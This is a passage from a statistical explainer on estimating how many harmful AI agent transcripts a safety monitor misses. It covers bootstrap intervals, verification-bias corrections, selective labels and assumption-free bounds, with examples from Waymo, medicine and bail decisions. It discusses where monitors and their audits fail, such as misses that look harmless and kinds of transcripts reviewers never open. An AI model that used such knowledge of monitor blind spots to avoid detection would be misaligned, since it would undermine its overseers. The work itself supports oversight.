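Rare positives cause another problem when the evaluator draws one random sample from all traffic and calculates recall from the positives in it. If the sample contains three positives, about 5% of resamples contain none, so their recall is undefined (zero divided by zero). Anglin excluded such resamples. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017), which deals with ratios of two small probabilities, finds no clear justification for excluding them but expects little harm if there are few. The delta method, the standard formula for approximating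 the variance of a ratio, is not a safe alternative, because it can also have poor coverage when the expected denominator is close to zero, according to *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019). That paper proves that the percentile bootstrap gives valid intervals for ratios in the limit of large samples, but this does not guarantee a valid interval when the sample has only three positives.

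### Copying the sampling design

A bootstrap imitates the way chance entered the data, so the resampling has to follow the same steps as the original sampling. If reviewers sampled separately from several groups, or strata, the evaluator resamples within each group and keeps its sample size fixed. A group that reviewers read in full stays fixed, as the flagged transcripts do in the running example. (If the claim is about future traffic, the number of flagged harmful transcripts also varies by chance, and the evaluator has to resample that group too.)

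Each resampled case also has to keep its weight. Without weights, the bootstrap in the example starts from the wrong estimate of 99% and gives a narrow interval whose lower bound, about 96%, is 16 percentage points above the true recall.

#### Linked cases

One incident can involve hundreds of agents. If 300 agents take part in the same attack and the monitor flags 294 of their transcripts, resampling single transcripts gives an interval of roughly 96% to 99%. The transcripts probably share instructions, tools and wording, however, so the monitor is likely to catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

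design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

B is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance due to differences between clusters. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for clusters of 300 is 31, so 300 linked transcripts carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

The cluster bootstrap draws whole incidents with replacement and keeps every transcript in each incident it draws. The hierarchical bootstrap first draws incidents and then resamples transcripts within each. Anglin compared the two on simulated texts by different people, with a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average and a ρ of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. (Both included a small-sample correction, described below.) With about three texts per person, the cluster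 bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were wider than necessary. An ordinary interval for a proportion, which ignores the clusters, contained the true value only about 65% of the time when 5 to 50 people each contributed about 30 texts.

Whether clustering matters depends on how the evaluator drew the sample and what the claim is about. When Anglin sampled 1,200 texts from the whole population instead of sampling people first, unadjusted intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time. Similarly, a random audit of single transcripts can estimate recall on last month's traffic without adjusting for incidents. A claim about next month's incidents needs that adjustment, because new attacks may be very different from past ones.

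Resampling by incident also brings back the shortage of data, because the sample size is now the number of incidents. If all 300 harmful transcripts come from one attack, every resample consists of copies of that attack and the interval has zero width. Resampling a single incident cannot show how recall varies between incidents.

#### Steps inside the loop

Any step that used the data to produce the estimate has to run again in each bootstrap replicate. If the evaluator chose the monitor's threshold on the same sample, they have to choose it again in each replicate. If the estimate includes a correction based on a second sample, such as transcripts that two people reviewed, they have to resample those transcripts and recalculate the correction in each replicate. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold or the correction and is too narrow.

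In Terres and colleagues' study, reviewers work in tiers. The first tier rejects obvious false alarms and passes on the rest, and higher tiers do the same until the last one confirms the true events. At any moment, each tier has read only part of its queue, so the estimated number of true events is the number confirmed divided by the share of its queue that each tier has read. Each bootstrap replicate simulates the whole process, from the arrival of candidate events to the last confirmation, and recalculates those shares.

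### Remedies for small counts

The parametric bootstrap, which resamples from a fitted model, can generate events that the data do not contain, but it does not help when an audit finds no misses. The estimated miss rate is then zero, so the model never generates a miss. Wang and colleagues show that, for a simple proportion, the parametric and percentile intervals are identical. Terres and colleagues tested their parametric bootstrap on simulated rare events, with a true rate of 11 events across five strata. When the first tier had read only a small share of the candidates, 90% intervals contained the true rate about 60% of the time. Even with a true rate of 58 events, coverage fell to 82%.

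The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, gives every case a random weight instead of a whole number of copies. The evaluator draws each weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. Every case remains in every replicate, which removes the 37% of replicates without a miss. But the lower bound in the running example hardly changes, because the 95th percentile of the exponential distribution is 3.0, and the percentile bootstrap's limit was also three copies. With no miss in the audit, the Bayesian bootstrap also gives 100%.

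To remedy this, Anglin smooths the data by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample before resampling. For F1, the evaluator adds one imaginary case to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. In the simulations for a single proportion, the smoothed bootstrap had acceptable coverage at every sample size from 10 to 250 and every true value from 50% to 95%. For F1, in samples of 30 to 100 texts with a tenth of them positive, its coverage was almost always at 95%, while the percentile bootstrap's rarely reached 90%.

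Too much smoothing can reduce coverage. With two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% at high true values and sample sizes below 50, because the imaginary cases pulled the whole interval below the true value. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a bootstrap built around the centre of the Wilson interval, where the amount of smoothing increases with the confidence level. With ten cases per sample and 10,000 resamples, average coverage fell from 69% for nominal 80% intervals to 48% for nominal 99.9% intervals.

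### The exponential bootstrap

Driverless-car companies, like operators of safety monitors, must estimate the rate of rare events from a small, unevenly sampled set of human reviews. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how Waymo evaluates new driving software. The company selects stretches of recorded driving, simulates how the new software would handle them, and automatically picks out candidate events, such as the car holding up traffic. Human reviewers then judge a sample of the candidates. Machine-learning models set the selection probabilities, so that promising candidates are more likely to reach a reviewer. Each confirmed event has a weight of one divided by its overall probability of selection, and the estimated event rate is the sum of the weights.

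For n confirmed events with weights w₁ to wₙ, one replicate of the exponential bootstrap works as follows.

1. Draw n + 1 independent numbers, e₁ to eₙ₊₁, from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Calculate the lower sum, w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ.
3. Add w\*\* × eₙ₊₁ to get the upper sum. The "next weight" w\*\* is the weight of one further, imaginary event.

After 10,000 replicates, the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lower sums to the 95th percentile of the upper sums.

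The imaginary event comes from a property of random arrivals. Suppose events arrive at an average rate of one per hour and an observer counts n of them in a period of unknown length. The period lasted at least until the nth arrival but ended before the next one. The sum of n exponential waiting times therefore gives a lower limit on the period's length, and the sum of n + 1 gives an upper limit. The upper limit includes an event that has not happened yet, which ordinary resampling leaves out.

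In the running example, every audited transcript has a weight of 20, so the next weight is also 20. The table shows the 95% lower bounds on recall from each method.

| Method | No miss in 49,900 | One miss in 49,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% | 57% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 100% | 57% |
| Percentile bootstrap with smoothing | 57% | 44% |
| Exponential bootstrap | 57% | 46% |
| Exact bound | 57% | 46% |

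The last two rows agree because the exponential bootstrap, as Chen and colleagues note, is essentially the exact interval for a Poisson count when all weights are equal. An evaluator with a simple random audit therefore gains nothing from the bootstrap. It becomes useful when the weights differ and no exact interval is available.

#### The monotonicity criterion

Terres and colleagues adapted an existing gamma interval for sums of weighted counts to Waymo's tiered review. The lower end is a percentile of a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution on the positive numbers) whose mean is the estimated rate and whose variance is the sum of the squared weights. For the upper end, they add an imaginary event with the largest weight. On the simulated rare events for which the parametric bootstrap's coverage fell to about 60%, the gamma interval's coverage was about 97%, compared with the intended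 90%, but it was up to three times as wide. They accept the extra width for safety-critical events because an interval that is too narrow could lead the company to release unsafe software.

Chen and colleagues object to gamma intervals for a different reason. They require both ends of the interval to rise when the evaluator adds a new type of event to the total, because the rate of all events cannot be lower than the rate of one type. Gamma intervals can violate this monotonicity criterion. In their example, category A has 100 events with a weight of 1, and the 90% interval for its rate is 84 to 118. Category B has one event with a weight of 100. The original gamma interval for both categories together is 68 to 565. The lower end falls from 84 to 68 even though the estimate doubles, because the one heavy event greatly increases the variance of the fitted gamma distribution. In the exponential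 bootstrap, an extra event adds a positive amount to every replicate, so neither end can fall unless the next weight does. For both categories together, a version of this bootstrap for weights that take only a few distinct values gives an interval of 103 to 576.

The same thing happened in Waymo's own data. Reviewers had confirmed 38 events of one category, with weights from 1 to 20, and one event of another, with a weight of 385. The table gives the 90% intervals for the rescaled event rates.

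| Method | First category | Both categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 148 to 468 | 141 to 2,035 |
| Exponential bootstrap | 149 to 472 | 226 to 2,060 |
| Poisson bootstrap | 149 to 323 | 171 to 1,372 |

The Poisson bootstrap multiplies each weight by a random whole number with mean 1, which is nearly the same as ordinary resampling. It satisfies the monotonicity criterion too, but its upper ends are much lower. (The paper gives the combined estimate as 385, which is the weight of the single event. The weights in its appendix add up to about 615.)

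An evaluator who reports misses by type of harm would face the same contradiction. With a gamma interval, the lower limit for all missed transcripts could be lower than the limit for data theft alone, and readers would reasonably distrust both figures.

#### Coverage in simulations

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated sets of about a million candidates. One in 1,000 candidates was a true event, and reviewers read at most 5% of each set. For each setting, they generated 10,000 data sets and calculated 90% intervals. When reviewers found very few true events, the Poisson bootstrap's intervals missed the true rate in almost 100% of the data sets. The exponential bootstrap kept its error rate to the intended 10% in most settings, but its intervals were wider. Its coverage was similar to that of the gamma interval with the same next weight, so its advantage over that method is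 monotonicity. A less conservative variant of the gamma interval did best when sampling was close to uniform but missed the true rate too often when sampling was strongly targeted.

The method's weak point is the choice of the next weight. Using the largest weight that the sampling plan allows would be safe, but that weight is often so large that the upper limit is useless. Chen and colleagues recommend the larger of the highest weight among the confirmed events and an estimate of the root mean square weight of true events. The estimate assumes that a case's probability of selection is proportional to its probability of being a true event, raised to a power γ. Uniform sampling corresponds to γ = 0, and γ = 0.5 minimises the variance. Higher values make the sampling "greedy", meaning that it concentrates on the most likely candidates and leaves unlikely ones with tiny selection probabilities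 and enormous weights.

If γ is really 0.9 and the evaluator assumes 0.5, more than 35% of the intervals can fail to contain the true rate at small review budgets. In another greedy design, none of the methods had adequate coverage until the budget was large enough. This matters for monitors because an audit that concentrates on transcripts with high suspicion scores is greedy, and it is least likely to find the monitor's misses that looked harmless. A large next weight allows for one such miss, but only if the evaluator can roughly estimate the weight that miss would have.

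Chen and colleagues derive the interval from a heuristic argument and support it with simulations, so unlike a Clopper–Pearson interval, it has no guaranteed minimum coverage. They also designed it for rates, whereas recall is a ratio. The recall bounds in the running example depend on reviewers having read every flagged transcript. If they had read only a sample, the evaluator would also have to allow for uncertainty in the figure of 80.

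### Selection bias and label error

All these methods account for chance variation in which cases reviewers read, but none can correct an error that is the same in every resample. Suppose that the evaluator of the example monitor runs no audit and relies on users to report harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. Users report two of the 20. The evaluator then has 82 known positives, 80 of them flagged, and estimates recall at 98%. The 95% percentile interval runs from 94% to 100%, far above the true value of 80%. With ten times as much traffic and the same reporting habits, the interval narrows to about 97% to 99%. Smoothing or adding an imaginary extra event would widen these intervals slightly, but they would still exclude 80%, because the data do not show that users report only one miss in ten.

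Systematic label errors have the same effect. If reviewers recognise every harmful transcript that the monitor flagged but only half of those it missed, they would find only ten misses even if they read all 998,000 unflagged transcripts. The estimated recall would be 89%, with no sampling error for an interval to reflect. Resampling copies the labels along with the transcripts, so a harmful transcript that a reviewer marked as harmless keeps that label in every replicate.

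Waymo's intervals depend on similar assumptions. Terres and colleagues assume that the automatic detector proposes every true event as a candidate and that the human labels are perfect. Chen and colleagues also make the first assumption. If the detector misses some kind of event, those events have zero probability of review, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. Chen and colleagues note that an evaluator can drop the assumption by also giving simulations without candidate events some chance of human review.

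## What goes wrong when only some cases are reviewed?

In a random audit, the evaluator knows how likely each transcript was to be read. Most labels, however, come from transcripts that the monitor flagged or a user reported, and these are more likely than the rest to be harmful. Many of the corrections for this selection come from medical research.

### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

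Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold. Researchers therefore know little about cancer in men below the threshold, as Cronin and Vickers (2008) point out in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Verification bias is the error that arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers illustrate it with an imaginary screening programme in which 500 patients have a scan.

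| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan caught 50 of the 55 biopsied patients who had the disease, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75% of patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal scans, so a missed case was much less likely to be counted than a caught one.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. By Bayes' rule,

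recall = P(flag) × P(harm | flag) ÷ [P(flag) × P(harm | flag) + P(no flag) × P(harm | no flag)]

The evaluator knows how many cases the test flagged, so only the two probabilities of harm require labels. Begg and Greenes assumed that reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same test result are equally likely to be positive. The formula then becomes

recall = N₁p₁ ÷ (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positives among the reviewed cases in each group. In the screening programme, the correction gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 with normal scans (400 × 5/40). This lowers recall to 57% and raises the share of healthy patients who have a normal scan from 58% to 91%.

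The correction can be large in real data too. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reanalyse data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them then had their coronary arteries examined directly. The scan's recall is 97.5% among those 471 and 81.9% (95% interval 68% to 93%) after the correction.

Precision was 45.7% before and after the correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision stays unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination, but not if doctors also consider other information about the patient. If researchers have recorded that information, they can apply the correction within groups of similar patients. Arifin and Yusof get a recall of 84.0% when they include age. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*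 extends the method to patients who have taken three screening tests. An evaluator could do the same with transcripts that have passed through several filters.

### Three wrong answers for the same monitor

Suppose users in the running example escalate 200 of the unflagged transcripts, and reviewers find ten of these harmful, in addition to the 80 harmful ones the monitor flagged.

| Calculation | Misses counted or estimated | Recall |
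|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts only | 0 | 100% |
| Flagged and escalated transcripts pooled | 10 | 89% |
| Begg–Greenes, with escalated transcripts treated as a random sample | 49,900 | 0.2% |
| Truth | 20 | 80% |

Unflagged transcripts had no chance of review, so reviewers could not have found a miss, and the first calculation always gives 100%. The Begg–Greenes formula gives no answer, because p₀ is zero divided by zero.

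Pooling overstates recall because reviewers read all 80 of the harmful transcripts that the monitor flagged but only ten of the 20 that it missed. The pooled recall would be right if harmful transcripts were equally likely to be reviewed whether or not the monitor flagged them. The pooled false positive rate is even further off. The monitor had flagged 1,920 of the 2,110 harmless transcripts that reviewers read, or 91%, while its true false positive rate is 0.19%.

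The third calculation applies the 5% rate of harm among the escalated transcripts to all 998,000 unflagged ones. This is valid only if users escalate harmless transcripts at the same rate as harmful ones. They escalated 50% of the harmful unflagged transcripts but only 190 of the 997,980 harmless ones, or 0.02%. As a result, a method that works well on heart scans is much less accurate here than making no correction, and this error can't be detected from the 2,200 reviewed transcripts.

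### Corrections that depend on a few misses

The Begg–Greenes correction can be unreliable even when its assumption holds. In the screening programme, p₀ comes from 40 biopsies. If two of those patients had been diseased instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 77%, rising to 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Doctors examined 122 of the 435 participants and found no misses, and the study reported a corrected recall of 100% without a confidence interval. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single miss would have lowered it to 70%.

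Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which the chance of a biopsy depended only on the test result, so the correction's assumption held. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75. With 10% of patients biopsied, the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. When they raised the share of patients biopsied to 60% but took almost all of them from those with high scores, that figure fell to 67%. The number of misses that reviewers find therefore matters more than the total number of reviews.

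A random audit cannot solve the problem of small numbers, but it removes the doubt about the assumption, because chance alone decides which unflagged cases reviewers read. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend the same design as in the earlier audit for algorithms that search medical records for a diagnosis, with a full review of the flagged patients and a simple random sample of m from the N₀ unflagged ones. If a share p of the sample turns out to be positive, the standard error of the estimated number of misses, N₀p, is

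N₀ × √[(1 − m/N₀) × p(1 − p) ÷ (m − 1)]

The factor 1 − m/N₀ shrinks to zero as the audit approaches a full review. For the earlier audit that found one miss in 49,900 transcripts, the standard error is 19.5 misses, almost as large as the estimate of 20. Tang and colleagues convert this into an interval for recall on the logit scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. Their interval is 37% to 96%, compared with an exact interval of 42% to 99%. Like the Wald interval, it fails when an audit finds no misses.

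### Selective labels

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning the true label. A judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. A bank does not observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. A monitor that blocks an agent's action creates the same problem, because the action's consequences never occur. In the running example, labels are missing for unflagged transcripts, but a monitor that blocks everything it flags can leave the flagged cases without outcomes.

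Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to know whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges. Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge was assigned 1,000 defendants and released 900.

1. Rank the 900 released defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk.
2. Remove the 200 with the highest risk, as if the algorithm had detained them. This leaves 700, or 70% of the original 1,000.
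3. Count how many of the 700 reoffended and divide by 1,000.
4. Compare the result with the same figure for judges who release 70% of their defendants.

The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar defendants, which random assignment of cases ensures. It also assumes that the algorithm would detain the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained. It cannot assess an algorithm that releases more than 90% of defendants, because nobody has observed outcomes at that release rate.

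Contraction measures how often released people reoffend, which is not enough to determine recall. Suppose 150 of the 900 released people reoffended, and the algorithm would have detained 70 of those 150 as well as the 100 people who were actually detained. If none of those 100 would have reoffended, the algorithm's recall is 70 out of 150, or 47%. If all of them would have, it is 170 out of 250, or 68%.

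#### Several decision-makers as an instrument

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and put the idea on a formal footing. They treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a label exists but is otherwise unrelated to the label. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one 60%. Of all the defendants assigned to each, 18% are released by the lenient judge and reoffend, and 11% are released by the strict judge and reoffend. Dividing the difference in the second figure by the difference in the first gives

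(18% − 11%) ÷ (90% − 60%) ≈ 23%

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, this is the reoffending rate among the 30% of defendants on whom they disagree. An evaluator who uses it as the rate for all defendants must assume that the unrecorded facts that make judges disagree about a case are unrelated to those that affect reoffending. Chen, Li and Mao call this assumption very strong. A judge's sense that a defendant is dangerous probably both influences the decision and predicts the outcome.

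An operator could create similar variation by randomly assigning traffic to monitors with different thresholds. The outcomes observed under the most permissive monitor would then include those of actions the stricter monitors would have blocked. As with the judges, actions that every monitor blocks would still have no outcomes.

### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

Inverse-probability weighting, which the earlier examples applied to random samples, can also correct for other kinds of uneven review. Let T be 1 for a flagged case, D be 1 for a positive and V be 1 for a reviewed case, and let π be the probability of review. Then

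recall = Σ VTD/π ÷ Σ VD/π

The sums run over all cases, but unreviewed ones contribute zero. If π depends only on whether the monitor flagged the case, this gives the same result as the Begg–Greenes formula. Evaluators often estimate π with a regression on recorded features such as a transcript's length, topic and suspicion score.

An alternative is to predict the missing labels. A model trained on reviewed cases gives every case a probability m of being positive, and the evaluator adds up these probabilities. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches by giving each case an adjusted label

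h = m + (V/π) × (D − m)

and calculating recall as Σ Th ÷ Σ h. For an unreviewed case, V is zero and the adjusted label is simply the prediction. For a reviewed case, the second term adds the model's error, scaled up to represent similar cases that nobody read.

Suppose a model predicts 50 harmful transcripts among the 998,000 unflagged ones, including 2.5 in the random audit of 49,900. Reviewers find one in the audit, so the model overpredicted by 1.5 there. Multiplying by the weight of 20 gives an overprediction of 30 for all unflagged transcripts, which lowers the estimate from 50 misses to 20. This estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is right, because correct weights make the correction cancel the model's errors on average, and a correct model's errors average zero whatever the weights.

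Plain weighting also gives 20 misses in this example. The model makes the estimate more precise only if it accurately predicts which transcripts are likely to be harmful, and it has very few positives to train on.

Both methods depend on two conditions.

- Missing at random: among cases with the same recorded features, review does not depend on the true label.
- Positivity: every case has a non-zero probability of review.

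Doubly robust estimation protects against a badly fitted model but not against a failure of either condition. In the running example, users escalated half of the misses, so each of the ten known misses should have a weight of 2. An evaluator who assumes that users escalate transcripts at random would give each a weight of 4,990. A model trained on the escalated transcripts would also overestimate the number of misses, because it would predict that about 5% of unflagged transcripts are harmful.

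#### Cases that nobody would review

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that positivity often fails under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no similar defendants with known outcomes to weight.

One proposal is to trust the experts where they agree. If a model of past decisions predicts less than a 5% chance that a case would get a label, the evaluator fills in the label that the experts' decision implies. A test of this method used calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. On the real data, filling in labels made no difference to the ROC curve, because the model almost never predicted a rejection with such certainty. In a second test, the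 labels were changed so that workers confidently and correctly rejected many more reports. A model trained only on investigated reports then performed badly on the others, but the evaluation showed this only when the test set included the filled-in cases.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that agreement may come from shared errors or biases, and that the observed data alone cannot show whether it does. The assumption is particularly risky when estimating a monitor's recall. If reviewers never open a certain kind of transcript because everyone considers it harmless, filling in "harmless" as the label means that every miss of that kind is counted as a correct decision.

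### What weighting recovered in simulations

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulates five ways labels can go missing. It uses 10,000 generated cases, about half of them positive, and a classifier that predicts every case's probability correctly. The classifier's true recall and precision are both 75%, and its ROC area is 0.84. The table shows the estimates from labelled cases alone.

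| Which cases get labels | Recall | Precision | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A random half | 75% | 75% | 0.84 |
| 2. Mostly cases that are hard to classify | 63% | 63% | 0.68 |
| 3. Mostly cases that are easy to classify | 85% | 85% | 0.91 |
| 4. All negatives and half the positives | 75% | 61% | 0.84 |
| 5. All positives and half the negatives | 75% | 86% | 0.84 |

In the second and third scenarios, a case's chance of being labeled depends on the classifier's inputs, and every measure in the table is wrong. In the last two scenarios, it depends only on the true label. Flagged and unflagged positives are then equally likely to be labeled, so recall stays correct, but precision changes with the share of positives.

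Weighting recovered the true values in all five scenarios. It worked in the last two, where labels were not missing at random, only because Corbin and colleagues had set the selection probabilities themselves and used them in the weighting. In practice, as they point out, evaluators have to estimate those probabilities. Weighting also made the estimates less certain where labels were unevenly distributed. In the second scenario, the weighted estimates of recall ranged from 72% to 79%, compared with 74% to 77% when every case had a label.

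None of the five scenarios matches the running example, where the chance of review depends on both the flag and the true label. They also provide little evidence about rare positives, because half of the simulated cases were positive.

#### Withholding alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues also studied three models that predict the results of common blood tests. They simulated alerts advising doctors not to order a test whose result was predictable. Each alert that prevents a test also removes a label, and the removed labels belong to the cases that are easiest for the model to predict. Evaluating the models only on the remaining tests underestimated their ROC areas by up to 20%. A hospital might therefore abandon a model that was working well.

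To solve this, Corbin and colleagues proposed withholding a small random share of alerts and giving those cases more weight. If the system withholds 5% of alerts, each of those cases gets a weight of 20. In the simulations, this recovered the true ROC area at every alert threshold and withholding rate they tried, although the estimates became noisier as the withholding rate fell. They rejected the alternative of estimating how often doctors follow the alerts and weighting the remaining cases accordingly, because doctors' decisions probably depend on things that the medical record leaves out.

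A monitor that blocks actions could use the same design, but withholding a block may let a harmful action through. An operator could instead pause the action and have a person judge it, which provides a label without the harm. The withheld blocks would show how many blocked actions were harmful. To measure misses, reviewers would still have to read some of the actions the monitor allowed.

### When recorded features do not explain who is tested

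Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied a case where labels depend on information outside the data. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The models' ROC areas were 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients.

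Nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, so Schubert and colleagues checked whether the models' scores predicted a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from random scores, which means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

The two groups were judged on different outcomes, which could explain some of the drop but probably not the reversal. Models trained at another hospital to recognise heart attacks, which often leave traces on an ECG, scored 0.68 to 0.71 for the same events in the same untested patients. A model trained there to recognise unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.31. Among untested patients, event rates fell from 34% in the tenth with the lowest angina scores to 6% in the tenth with the highest.

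The proposed explanation is that doctors are unlikely to catheterise a patient with a normal ECG unless something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood marker. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease. Schubert and colleagues simulated this by assuming that 70% of cases were invisible on the ECG and that doctors mostly tested patients with other warning signs. Their settings imply the following disease rates.

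| ECG | Tested patients with disease | Untested patients with disease |
|---|---|---|
| Most normal | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% |

A model trained on tested patients ranks a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, which is the wrong order for untested patients. Its area under the ROC curve in that group was 0.378. Schubert and colleagues weighted the training cases by the probability of testing. The area stayed at 0.378 when they estimated that probability from the ECG alone, but rose to 0.638 when they also used the other information doctors had. Training the model only on disease that is visible on an ECG also raised the area to 0.638.

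This experiment used weights to train a model rather than evaluate one, but missing information causes the same problem in both cases. A user who escalates an innocent-looking transcript often knows something the transcript does not contain, such as that money has left an account, and weights based on the transcript's contents cannot correct for that.

### Bounds that assume nothing

If an evaluator cannot justify any assumption about the unreviewed cases, the data still limit what recall can be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in the 1990s. The share of positives among all cases is

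share reviewed and positive + share unreviewed × positive rate among the unreviewed

Only the last rate is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to each extreme gives the lowest and highest values compatible with the data.

In the running example, at least ten unflagged transcripts are harmful. If no other unflagged transcripts are harmful, recall is 80 out of 90, or 89%. If all 997,800 unreviewed transcripts are harmful, recall is 0.008%, a lower limit that rules out almost nothing. If the labels are right, recall on this traffic cannot exceed 89%, because reviewers have read every flagged transcript and found 80 harmful ones, and any further misses would only lower recall. A developer who claims 95% would then be wrong.

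The same calculation for Arifin and Yusof's heart scan also gives a wide range for recall, from 14% to 99.6%, because 82% of the patients were never examined.

Comparing several decision-makers can narrow the range. Of the lenient judge's defendants in the earlier example, 18% were released and reoffended and 10% were detained, so between 18% and 28% of all defendants would reoffend if released. For the strict judge, the range is 11% to 51%. When cases are randomly assigned, both ranges describe the same population, so the true rate must lie where they overlap. Here the overlap is the lenient judge's range. A strict judge can narrow it only by releasing some people whom the lenient judge would detain. Chen, Li and Mao prove that, under the instrument's conditions, this overlap is the narrowest range possible without further assumptions.

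They also compared methods on 10,459 approved loans, hiding some of the repayment outcomes to imitate decisions by ten bank officers. Weighting by recorded features performed about as well as no correction, because an unrecorded factor also influenced the decisions. Classifiers trained on the bounds did better than those trained on the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula's assumption was true. They attribute this to the formula dividing one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable.

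#### Narrowing the range

Sensitivity analysis adds assumptions one at a time and reports how the answer changes. The table applies this to the running example.

| What the evaluator assumes or adds | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.008% to 89% |
| Unreviewed transcripts are harmful no more often than escalated ones | 0.2% to 89% |
| Users escalate at least one miss in ten | 44% to 89% |
| Users escalate at least one miss in four | 67% to 89% |
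| A random audit of 49,900 finds one miss (95% confidence) | 46% to 89% |

The second row requires only that users escalate transcripts at least as accurately as chance would, which is easy to believe. But the floor barely changes, and it matches the 0.2% from the Begg–Greenes formula. That figure is defensible as a lower limit, though useless as an estimate. The next two rows have much higher floors because they rest on a much stronger assumption about users. The audit produces a similar result through random selection alone.

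Statisticians have formalized this analysis. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that replaces the assumption behind Begg–Greenes with a ratio k, the probability that a positive is reviewed divided by the probability that a negative with the same test result is reviewed. The evaluator calculates recall for a range of plausible values of k. For the heart scan, if k is 1 among patients with a positive scan and between one half and two among those with a negative scan, recall is between 72% and 90%. Kosinski and Barnhart's version plots every combination of recall and specificity (the share of negatives left unflagged) that the data allow. Bayesian versions use a prior distribution for k instead of a range.

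A range of one half to two would be far too narrow for the monitor. Among unflagged transcripts, the true ratio is about 2,600, because users escalated half of the harmful ones and 0.02% of the harmless ones. Assuming a ratio of 100 gives a recall of 13%, and assuming 1,000 gives 60%. Few people can judge whether the ratio should be 100 or 1,000. The share of harmful transcripts the monitor missed that users escalate provides the same information and is easier to discuss.

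The evaluator can also work backwards from a recall claim. Recall of at least 50% requires at most 80 misses, so users must have escalated at least one in eight of them. Recall of at least 70% requires at most 34 misses, so users must have escalated at least about 29%. To estimate the share users escalated, the evaluator needs misses found in some other way, such as by an audit. If the audit finds only one miss, whether users had already escalated it is very little evidence about the rest.

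## Which cases should be reviewed on a fixed budget?

A random audit needs no assumptions about why people reviewed some cases and not others, but it spends almost its whole budget on harmless ones. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost grows as positives become rarer. To estimate recall from a simple random sample of all traffic, reviewers have to read about

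recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (prevalence × standard error²)

cases. For a standard error of 5 percentage points in the running example, that is 640,000 transcripts. If reviewers have already read the 2,000 flagged transcripts, they still need a random audit of about 340,000 unflagged ones to reach the same precision. With a budget of 5,000, they would probably find no misses and could claim a recall of only 12%.

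An unflagged case that scores just below the threshold is usually more likely to be a missed positive than one with a very low score. An evaluator can use the scores to set each case's probability of being reviewed, then weight each reviewed case by the inverse of that probability.

### Over-sampling flagged cases

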